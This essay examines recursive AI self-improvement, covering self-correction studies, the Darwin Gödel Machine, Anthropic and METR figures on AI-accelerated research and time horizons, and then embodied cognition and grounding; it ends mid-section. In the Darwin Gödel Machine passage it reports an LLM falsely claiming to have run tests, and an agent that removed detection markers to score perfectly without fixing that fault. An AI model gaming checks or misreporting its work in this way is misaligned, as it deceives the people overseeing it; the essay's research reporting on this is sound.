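LLMs were at first surprisingly bad at correcting their own reasoning. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review and correct its answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, and a second round of review lowered it to 89%. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, also got slightly worse. It couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong, but it could often correct them when told. When the researchers identified the wrong answers and had it reconsider only those, its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

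Training narrowed that gap within a year. Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with a model that scored 52.6% on competition mathematics at the first attempt and 41.4% after revising its answers. They then used reinforcement learning to reward successful revisions, and the retrained model scored 60% at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. An agent that can run the program it has just written has a further advantage, because an error message provides new information, which another review by the same network may not.

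Models can also make lasting improvements by training on their own answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained on problems with checkable answers, without worked human solutions at that stage. Its score on a mathematics contest for high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its chains of thought also became longer, and it reviewed its steps more often, although DeepSeek hadn't shown it how.

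A system called SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT built in 2025, comes closer to learning how to learn. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. It is then trained briefly on those notes, which changes its weights, and answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers. Before reading, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to 33.5%, and adding notes the model wrote before any reinforcement learning raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, it reached 47%, slightly more than when it trained on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But as SEAL was trained on one passage after another, it forgot the earlier ones.

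However, a change to a model's weights need not be a lasting gain. In January 2026 Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues used test-time training to let an open LLM keep learning while it worked on one hard problem, intending to keep only the answer. The model improved on the best known result for a problem of Paul Erdős and wrote faster code for graphics chips.

These systems show that machines can improve themselves to some extent, but in each case people wrote the learning algorithm and decided what counted as success.

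### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, argued that a machine might eventually take over the design work as well. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
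4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument from self-improvement to an explosion needs a premise about how hard each improvement is. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, and each later gain is r times as large as the one before. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20 points. If r is 1, every gain is 10 points. The gains keep growing only if r is greater than 1. Even when r is 1, an explosion could still happen in a short time if better machines also work faster, because each generation would arrive sooner than the last. The value of r doesn't follow from Good's definition.

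Evidence from other technologies suggests that improvements tend to get harder. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. People kept up the pace by hiring more researchers, and AI could do so by running more copies of itself, if the copies were good enough and there were enough chips to run them.

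Good also compared the machine with the cleverest individual, but thousands of people design a modern AI system, using tools and ideas from many thousands more. A machine better than any one of them might still do worse than all of them together. However, a company could run many copies of the machine, which weakens this objection.

A modest version of the self-improvement loop already exists. In May 2025 Google announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses Gemini models to write and test programs. It found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini itself, which cut the training time by 1%. But a saving that small does little to make the next AlphaEvolve better at finding savings.

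### Programs that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, worked out in 2003 what a program would need in order to rewrite itself without ever making a mistake it could have foreseen. He called it the Gödel machine. It contains a program for solving problems, a precise description of its own code and hardware, a set of axioms about its environment, and a measure of success, u. Part of the program searches for proofs. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that

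u(rewrite now) > u(keep searching).

The rewrite can change any of the machine's code, including the part that searches for proofs. Comparing a rewrite with continuing to search takes into account all the other rewrites the machine might find later. Schmidhuber could therefore show that the machine won't make a small improvement if it can prove that waiting is better.

Because of Gödel's theorem, a Gödel machine may be unable to prove that a rewrite is an improvement even when it is. A more practical problem is that hardly any useful change to a large program comes with a proof that it will help in the outside world. An engineer who gives an agent a better search tool expects it to be useful, but couldn't derive this from axioms. Nobody has built a Gödel machine that does useful work.

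In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues replaced proof with trial and error in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It starts with one agent, an LLM in a simple harness that can run commands and edit files. In each round:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. An LLM reads the records of tasks that the parent failed and proposes a change to the parent's code.
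3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that change.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included letting later agents view part of a file instead of all of it and try several solutions before choosing one.

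The comparisons Zhang and colleagues ran are more informative than the final score. When only the original agent made edits, so improved agents never improved others, the SWE-bench score reached only 39%. This lower score is direct evidence of recursion, since it shows that better agents also made better changes. When the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, its score stalled at 23%, which suggests that it needed some apparently mediocre agents as starting points for later improvements.

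The system rewrote only the harness, and the LLM's weights stayed the same. It also couldn't change the tests or the rule for choosing parents. A run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. The researchers asked one agent to reduce a fault in which the LLM falsely reported running tests. They detected the fault by looking for certain markers in the LLM's records, and the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers without fixing the fault.

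### Claude's part in building Claude

Only a company with a great many chips can redesign the LLM itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives figures for how much of this work Claude models do. It divides the work into engineering, such as writing code and running the training, and research, such as deciding which experiments to try.

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' changes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, which is a reason for caution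 about AI-written code in general.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with it.

Anthropic's staff believe the gain is larger. In a March poll of 130 people in its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards thought it had saved them 20% of their time. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size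 and framing.

Two experiments measured results instead of impressions. In one, which Anthropic repeats for every new model, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the result doesn't mean that Claude itself could be trained 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more reliable, because they all started from the same code.

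The other experiment was closer to research. Agents running on Claude worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that they closed:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor was how well the weak model did alone, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between them in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

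The agents worked for 800 hours, while the people would have put in about 80 hours between them in a normal week. But the agents' work cost $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, which is cheap for research. More seriously, the method the agents found didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The experiment shows that agents can do research when somebody gives them a good measure of success, but it doesn't test whether they can find one themselves.

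Anthropic concedes that people are still better at choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends, though its models are getting better at suggesting the next step in an investigation. But it argues that brilliant new ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and trying again. Even if Claude never develops good judgement about research, people who delegate the rest of the work can direct much more research.

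How much faster this makes the whole process depends on what remains. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the total becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster, a formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose 90% of the work became 52 times faster and the rest didn't change. The whole would become about 8.5 times faster, and even infinitely fast agents could bring it only to 10. Anthropic has met this problem already, since Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

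OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. It announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

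Anthropic's account of its own success needs an outside check, and METR has provided one. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

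The figures in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) come from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The earlier period runs from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main calculation from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
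| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Calculation with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The figure of 1.4 is an uncertain measure of how much Anthropic has sped up. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Including unreleased models also matters. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

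METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Outsiders cannot check the main reasons for these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Claude for the work, and it acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without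 that conflict reviewed their work.

Whether the true figure is just above or just below 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

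A doubling of progress would require researchers to be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the reasoning. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods, and only the methods have sped up, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

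rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiments).

Without extra computing power, a company would need nine times the labour to triple the rate of progress and four times to double it. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for two thirds of the result instead of half, tripling the rate would take only about 5.2 times the labour. The agreement with staff reports is weak support, because METR's programmers misjudged their own speed by a wide margin.

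Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thinks the central finding is significant despite the gaps, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI from speeding up AI development further in the next year. However, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

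### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizons provide more public evidence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the leading models' 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic puts the more recent doubling time at roughly four months, which would raise annual growth from about 3.3-fold to about eightfold. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest its tasks could measure. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November.

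METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success at a task from the time skilled people took to do it. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means a success rate of about 50% across two-hour tasks, not on each one. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people were new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

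The time-horizon scale itself is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent speed of past progress may come from models crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, but this can't explain the latest gains, which are on much longer tasks.

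A larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style projections with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He estimates that the leading models in September had a projected horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, 133 times the figure from OpenAI's own data (about 12 minutes). When he compares matching models, the ratio is still 33. Part of the difference could come from real assignments that are impossible or badly explained, an objection Naam discusses.

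The same OpenAI data look better at lower reliability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. So the horizon for real research at OpenAI is probably around two to four hours at 50% reliability, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The difference between 50% and 80% reliability matters a great deal to someone who wants to leave an agent alone with a project, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

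### What counts as the self

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. A team of agents usually consists of copies of one model with the same training. Without outside input, he argues, they converge on the same ideas, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until only noise is left. Improvement needs a source of variety and a signal of which changes are better. In present systems, people provide most of this by writing the tests and choosing the problems.

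He cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers that human authors had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design studies, carry them out and evaluate the results. The human researchers then graded the work. The agents handled the engineering but did very badly at the rest. They did not use feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed.

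This is good evidence about the agents in that experiment. But if needing outside help means that machines can't improve *themselves*, then hardly any human improvement counts as self-improvement either. S.F. needed researchers to read him the digits. Vul and Pashler's volunteers gained far more from another person's guess than from their own second guesses. Schoolchildren don't write the syllabus or mark the exams, and a person raised without any language would not invent calculus.

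We can draw the boundary of the self in several places. If the self is Claude's weights, Claude doesn't improve itself, because Anthropic decides when to train the next model and on what. If the self is an agent with its harness, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself within limits that people set. If the self is Anthropic's staff and models together, it improves itself much as a university does. A new Claude is arguably a successor rather than the same system, so when Claude helps design it, the closest human comparison may be parents and children.

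Engineers can probably supply variety. Keeping an archive of different agents raised the Darwin Gödel Machine's score from 23% to 50%, and a company could also run agents with different training, or models from several developers. Judging what counts as an improvement is harder. The agent that deleted the markers had a score to maximise and no standard of its own by which deleting them was a failure. People also game their targets, as when schools teach to the test, but other people can notice and change the test. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in November 2026, so models were not yet ready to take over that job, though no theorem shows that only people can do it.

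## Embodied cognition: what knowledge and skill owe to a body

The agents that rewrite their own code never have to pick anything up. Supporters of embodied cognition think this matters, because in their view having and using a body partly constitutes thinking or shapes it deeply. Three claims often go under that name, and evidence for one of them may tell us nothing about the others:

- The grounding claim is that a symbol such as the word "cat" means something to a system only if something other than more symbols connects it to cats.
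- The body claim is that only a system with a body can make that connection.
- The constitution claim is that thinking partly consists of bodily activity, such as faint re-enactments of seeing, touching and moving.

A program with a camera or an internet connection might have all it needs if the grounding claim is true and the constitution claim is false. But if the constitution claim is true, such a program doesn't think as people do, however well it performs.

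### A dictionary, an octopus and a can collector

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the grounding claim its standard form in 1990. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, he compares a computer that manipulates symbols with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads the learner only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean.

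Harnad's solution grounds symbols in two kinds of representation. Iconic representations resemble what reaches the senses, such as the outline a horse casts on the retina. Categorical representations are detectors, some innate and some learned, for the features that all horses share. A system with detectors for horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a striped horse" and recognise the first zebra it sees. So most words can get their meaning from other words, as long as some get theirs from these representations.

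Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the grounding claim to language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, though it has never seen either island. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. Small talk goes well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears and sticks are. The argument behind the story is short:

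1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form (the letters or sounds) and something outside language.
2. A system trained only on form never encounters the other side of that relation.
3. So it cannot learn meaning.

The step from 2 to 3 is the doubtful one. People write about the world they live in, so the form of their sentences carries a good deal of information about it. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) describes vocabulary as a compressed record of distinctions that earlier generations found useful. It argues that a network good enough at predicting text ends up modelling the world people were writing about, including which things look alike and what causes what. For example, models trained only on text can report that red is more like orange than like green.

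The octopus also had very little to learn from. It overheard only two people, whereas an LLM has read a great many descriptions of bears and sticks, and a current one will give the islander sensible advice. Bender and Koller could reply that the islander supplies the meaning and the model supplies only the words. But then the model's lack of meaning makes no difference to what it can do. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick proposes a fair test in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*: if grounded and ungrounded systems turn out to represent concepts in the same way, we have little reason to think grounding matters to the question.

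Even a perfect version of the argument would apply only to systems trained on form alone. The strongest models of 2026 also take in images, and when used as agents, they get feedback on whether the programs they write run. Harnad still holds that chatbots lack the sensorimotor grounding people have. In *Language writ large* he suggests that they do so well without it because of constraints in language itself, which show up only at a very large scale.

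The claim that intelligence needs a body owes much to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Robots in the early 1980s typically built an internal map, planned a route on it and only then moved, often very slowly. Brooks instead gave his robots layers of simple behaviour. One layer steered away from obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a higher one sent it towards places worth exploring. Each layer linked sensors to motors fairly directly, with no central map. A robot called Herbert, built in his laboratory at MIT, went round the offices collecting empty drink cans. Brooks concluded in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that intelligence should be built up from perception and action in the real world. Herbert is good evidence that a robot can use its surroundings in place of a detailed internal model, but it doesn't show that a system with such a model needs a body.

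The constitution claim comes largely from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. Many cognitive scientists had treated concepts as abstract symbols in a "language of thought", with no trace of the senses through which people acquired them. Barsalou proposed in 1999 that someone who thinks about a dog partly re-runs the brain states involved in seeing, hearing and stroking dogs. He and others call this approach grounded cognition. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* points out that the approach doesn't require all grounding to come from the body. Regular features of the environment, such as gravity's constant downward pull, can also shape concepts.

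### An argument for grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept the grounding claim and reject the body claim. They define embodiment as presence in the physical world, and grounding as a consistent, causal link between symbols and a reality outside them. That reality can be digital. Their argument, slightly condensed, is this:

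1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience.
2. Motivation requires ranking some states as better than others. The ranking has to come from outside the symbols, so it needs grounding, but it doesn't need a body.
3. Prediction needs neither, since LLMs predict language well enough to pass for people.
4. Understanding causes requires acting and observing the results in an environment with consistent rules. A digital environment can have such rules.
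5. Learning from experience requires ranking outcomes and finding ways to reach the better ones. Programs have done this in chess and Go.
6. So intelligence requires grounding but not a body.

They checked premise 1 against five published definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's. They also imagined an agent that lives on a server and must earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It could sell bug fixes or small programs, track which earned the most, and do more of that. A cooperative person would transfer money and pass bot checks for it but contribute no ideas.

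The two parts of the conclusion need different support. A body is unnecessary if the four properties are sufficient for intelligence, but grounding is necessary only if intelligence requires at least one of the properties that depend on it. Someone who would call a program intelligent because it answered every question correctly, whether or not it wanted anything, can agree that a body is unnecessary and still deny that grounding is necessary.

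A defender of the body claim will probably attack premise 2. Animals rank states as better or worse because some states are fatal, and several theories tie intelligence to the body's need to maintain itself. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just one difficult, long-running goal, and that another sufficiently difficult goal would work just as well.

Ma and Narayanan give people's ratings of an LLM's answers as an example of grounding, but the raters have bodies. So did the people who wrote the training text, and the agent on the server has a helper with hands. These examples may show only that a system can do without its own body if it can draw on other people's. Chess is a clearer case, because the rules alone determine who has won, but it is a very narrow domain. Still, the claim is that an intelligent system must have a body *itself*, and people constantly rely on others' experience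 too. For example, hardly anyone who knows that the Antarctic is cold has been there.

Another objection is that a digital environment carries too little information, and that some of what a craftsman knows can't be put into words. Ma and Narayanan reply with a theorem from signal processing: if a signal contains no frequency above f, samples taken more than 2f times a second are enough to reconstruct it exactly. People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 hertz, so a compact disc stores 44,100 samples a second. The theorem shows that sampling a continuous signal need not lose information, but it doesn't help when nobody has recorded the signal, as with what a baker's hands feel when the dough is ready.

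Ma and Narayanan concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, and that bodily experience may be the only practical way to acquire an intuitive grasp of physics. They argue against a fixed limit, but their argument allows for a long-lasting gap.

### What people blind from birth know about appearance

John Locke thought that no amount of explanation could teach a blind person what colours are. He supposed that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean the way marigolds feel. Psychologists have since tested how much people know about things they have never been able to see.

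In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people who had been blind from birth to sort Braille cards naming 30 animals into piles by the animals' shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. Sighted people did the same with printed cards. The researchers also measured how easily sighted people put each feature into words, using an index that rises when people need few words and choose the same ones.

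| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups (1 = perfect) | Ease of putting into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, the feature that sighted people describe most easily. If they had mainly memorised descriptions they had heard, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues think that blind people instead infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Blind people grouped bats with mammals for texture and with birds for shape, as one would expect if they knew that a bat is a flying mammal. This method fails for colour because an animal's kind is a poor guide to its colour, as with pigs and flamingos, which are both pink.

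Blind participants also made fewer fine distinctions when they ranked animals by size. Their rankings matched a reference ranking from sighted people on about 50% of the scoring measure, compared with 81% for other sighted people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that, in this work, both groups judged elephants larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows.

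Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Marina Bedny's group studied colour again in 2021, in three experiments with 20 blind and 19 sighted people. The blind participants understood how colour works much as the sighted ones did. They judged, for example, that two strawberries are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. They also made similar inferences about invented objects from each object's category alone. According to Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (2021), the researchers suspect that blind people learn this through conversation and reading, but don't know at what age.

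In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues compared blind people, sighted people and GPT-4. They asked how many colours objects such as a book of fairy tales or an instruction manual were likely to have. On average, a blind person's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for another sighted person's estimates. The blind participants' estimates also closely followed separate ratings of how useful it is for each object to be colourful. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

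GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both groups. Its explanation of its answer about instruction manuals included "Most I've seen usually have a base color", although GPT-4 had presumably seen none. Hauptman and colleagues describe this version as trained only on text, but other researchers classify GPT-4 as trained on images too, so language alone may not have produced the result.

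These studies are strong evidence against Locke, because they show that a person can acquire a structured, useful knowledge of colour without ever seeing it. They are weaker evidence against the body claim, because blind people can still touch, hear and walk around. They have held strawberries, for example, which an LLM has never done. No single sense is necessary for a rich understanding of the world, but a person may still need at least one.

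The constitution claim has somewhat better support. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes brain scans in which blind adults responded differently to words for things they couldn't perceive, such as "rainbow", than to abstract words such as "freedom". Their responses to "rainbow" also differed from those to "rain", which they could feel. So sensory experience affects how the brain handles a word, even when people can use the word well without that experience.

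Lacking language may harm reasoning more than lacking sight. Lupyan and colleagues cite studies of deaf children who grew up without a conventional sign language. These children had trouble with some spatial tasks and with working out what other people believe, although they could see, move and handle things normally.

### Understanding hands without having any

Studies of people born without arms or hands test the constitution claim more directly. In the 1990s, Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues found neurons in monkeys that fire both when the animal performs an action and when it watches someone else perform it. They proposed that we understand an action immediately because our own motor system imitates it internally. People who have never had hands have no hand movements to imitate, so on this theory they should find other people's hand movements hard to interpret.

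People mostly don't need to imitate an action inwardly to understand it. In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) reported eight experiments with people born with absent or severely shortened arms. These participants perceived, predicted and remembered hand and arm actions as well as other people did. Most people see a moving arm as slightly further along its path than it is, except where that position would be awkward for a human joint. Researchers had taken this bias as a sign of inner imitation, but the participants had it too, even though they couldn't imitate the movements.

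Vannuscorps and Caramazza later modified their conclusion in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023). They added three participants to an earlier group of five and compared all eight with 27 people who had typical limbs. Four of the eight had no hands, while the others had at least some fingers. In one experiment, an actress mimed actions such as playing the guitar. Viewers saw a third of a second of each video, then longer versions in small steps until they recognised the action. The eight needed a median of 4.3 steps and the comparison group 4.7.

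Another experiment showed an actor only as 12 moving dots on his joints. The seven participants who had legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the others, but did just as well on leg actions (18 against 17). They recognised nearly all of the same arm actions in ordinary videos, so they knew the actions and had trouble only when they had very little visual information.

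Vannuscorps and Caramazza doubt that people born without arms develop an unusual way of seeing to compensate, partly because of a patient, J.R., who lost the ability to perform actions as an illness damaged the motor areas of his brain. Over three years, he continued to recognise other people's actions as quickly and accurately as before. However, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, found that people born with one hand made more errors in judging whether some pictures showed a left or a right hand. People who had lost a hand later didn't show the same pattern.

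Together, these results suggest that inner imitation helps people understand actions but is not what the understanding consists of. It seems to help most with difficult cases, much as lip-reading helps in a noisy room. A strong version of the constitution claim holds that nobody can properly understand hand actions without the motor machinery for them. This is very hard to reconcile with the four participants who had no hands, since they recognised every arm action in the ordinary videos.

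### Asking a language model about the smell of flowers

LLMs offer a more extreme test, because they have no ordinary senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,400 words on scales that psychologists had already used with people. Some scales covered emotion, size or how easy a thing is to imagine. Others covered the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, or movement, such as how much one experiences it by using the torso.

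People disagree about such things, so the researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with each other. They made one comparison for each model on each scale, and the table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Type of question | Comparisons in which the model matched people |
|---|---|
| Emotion, size, imageability and similar | 16 of 28 |
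| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six matches on the senses and movement. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM and Gemini had none.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether training on images helped. They assumed that GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM on text alone. GPT-4 improved most on the scales closely tied to sight, as it should have if images were responsible for its better results. How closely a scale was tied to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and the companies haven't published enough about the training to isolate the effect of images.

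These were early models, and their poor ratings may not have come from having no body. A model might have the relevant information but not use a 0-to-5 scale the way people do. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested this with a later model, GPT-4o-mini, in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They trained it further on people's ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572. For every pair of test words, they calculated how much the two words' ratings differed. "Pasta", for example, should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses". With this training, the correlation between the model's differences and the human ones rose from 0.192 to 0.724.

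The model improved after training on a few thousand rows of numerical ratings, without smelling or touching anything. Most of what it needed must already have been there from its original training, or have been very easy to learn from the ratings. The improvement carried over between languages, since a model trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.577 in English. A version trained only on sensory ratings also got somewhat better at questions about movement.

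But the improvement hardly carried over between tasks. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on similar information presented as questions and answers, its ratings barely changed. Someone who knows what shouting is like can use that knowledge in any format, so the training may have taught the model a skill closer to filling in questionnaires. GPT-4o-mini can process images, yet before the extra training its ratings for sight correlated at −0.08 with people's. Access to pictures is evidently not enough to make a model answer questions about seeing as people do.

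Ratings measure only what a system can report about experience, so a model could match people's ratings on every scale and still lack physical skills such as threading a needle.

### Why tidying a room is harder than chess

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Ma and Narayanan think this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, still applies to AI, and give grasping an object as an example.

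Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are still rather bad at it and have to concentrate. On this account, we can't tell much about how much calculation a task takes from how hard it feels. Picking up a wet glass, for example, feels effortless because the brain does the calculation without our noticing.

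Another explanation is that robots have less data to learn from. Developers could train LLMs on an enormous stock of existing text, but there was no comparable record of how people use their hands. Robots also practise more slowly. A chess program can play millions of games against itself overnight, while a robot learning to wash up has to practise in real time, and any plates it breaks must be replaced. Simulators help robots learn to walk, but cloth, food and liquids are hard to simulate accurately.

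Companies have been closing the data gap by having people operate robots or wear recording devices. In November 2025 the company Generalist announced that it had 270,000 hours of recordings of real objects being handled, which is about 46 years of a person's waking life. Its robots were still less handy than a plumber of that age, so skill must also depend on how a robot learns from its data, the quality of its hands and its sense of touch.

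### From pictures and words to movements

Many of the most capable robots now run on a vision-language-action model, which is a network that takes in images and an instruction and puts out movements. It works in a loop:

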